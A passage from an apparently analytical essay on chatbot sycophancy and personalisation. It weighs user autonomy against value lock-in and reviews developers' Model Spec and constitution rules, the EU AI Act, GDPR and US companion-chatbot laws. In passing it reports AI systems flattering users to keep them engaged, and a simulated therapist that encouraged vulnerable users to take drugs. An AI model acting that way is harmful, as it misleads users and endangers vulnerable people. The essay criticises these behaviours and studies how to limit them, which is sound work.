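Any limit on agreement conflicts with what many users choose, as Ibrahim and colleagues' unlabelled comparison showed. Gârbacea answers that people also have preferences about their preferences. For example, many would rather not live in a filter bubble, even if they enjoy each article in it. A developer could respect both kinds of preference by choosing the answer y that maximises user u's satisfaction, S(y,u), while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints, D(y) ≥ d.

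The result then depends on who sets d. If users set it, those who most enjoy agreement can choose zero, but developers who set it for them are overruling adults about what they should hear. This is the autonomy objection to systems that disagree uninvited. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter has not asked whether to resign, and a chatbot that raises the question treats her as though she hadn't thought about it. The chatbot may also be wrong, because it relies on a short and possibly mistaken profile of her.

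However, constant agreement can also reduce autonomy. Gârbacea, like Leuenberger, worries that people whose present preferences are always satisfied may never reconsider them, a risk known as value lock-in. On this view, autonomy includes being able to revise what one wants. Gârbacea adds that a generic chatbot isn't neutral, because training on averaged preferences imposes the majority's norms on everyone else.

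OpenAI takes a middle position in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. A passage in the October 2026 version, reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concerns a user who is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that they could regret it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection "as a decision the user has already made". According to the passage, a model that privately decides what people really want risks paternalism.

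That seems right for most cases because it distinguishes disagreeing with people from overruling them. When the woman asks whether she should leave, she has invited an honest answer. If she asks only for the letter, one sentence about a serious consequence she may have missed is a small imposition, but repeating it after she has decided would be nagging.

The position is harder to apply to someone who is becoming ill and has impaired judgement. A framework for people with psychotic disorders, described in an abstract reprinted by Slashdot, includes "digital advance statements" along with personalised instructions, reflective check-ins and escalation safeguards. In psychiatry, an advance statement records how a patient wants to be treated if they become unwell. In a digital one, the user could ask a chatbot to stop discussing a particular belief, or to suggest calling a named friend. The user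 would then have invited the challenge in advance, although the chatbot would still have to recognise when the statement applied.

### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy before the latest update. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model is meant to help users, not flatter them, and the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. This is close to the standard that the substance of an answer should stay the same if the user's opinion were different.

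The update of 29 October 2026 reorganised OpenAI's Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also added a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary of several pages of this guidance, the model should adjust to a user's history but not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request, or reveal private information. Where possible, it should use what it knows silently or naturally.

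The warning about overgeneralising applies directly to the note about loyalty. The preference for silent use has a drawback, however, because a user who can't tell that an answer drew on their profile can't discount it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, also reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules to let style follow users' preferences more closely. The new Spec therefore allows more mirroring of style while discouraging careless use of personal history.

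OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This would rule out flattering people to keep them talking, but OpenAI decides which time on the site is beneficial.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection.

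These documents all describe intended behaviour. As Cornelißen points out, OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. An outsider could fairly easily check whether a model follows the rule on sycophancy by asking it the same question with opposite opinions in the profile, as Wang and colleagues did.

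### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar threshold of harm.

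The ban covers severe exploitation but not ordinary flattery. A product that behaved like Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist, which encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, might well meet its conditions. The remark about loyalty almost certainly wouldn't, because it would be hard to show that it was purposefully manipulative or likely to cause significant harm.

Data-protection law covers the profile itself. Under the EU's GDPR, people can get a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have data erased. They can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing. The right of access works in practice, since Dash and colleagues' 80 participants used it to get their ChatGPT records. An interpretation is harder to correct than a date of birth, because the woman would need to show that "stays too long out of loyalty" was inaccurate.

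Inferences can also have special protection. The ICO gives the example of a personalised tutor whose records could be used to infer a pupil's religious or philosophical views. The developer may then be processing special category data under the UK GDPR and need an additional legal basis. These rights limit what data a company holds and how it uses that data, but they don't require the system's answers to be balanced.

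In the United States, New York and California were early to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, and its definition includes remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones. Operators must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention protocol. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and every three hours they must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

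These laws address crises and the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person. Neither limits how readily a companion may agree with an adult, or how it may use the memories that bring it under New York's definition.
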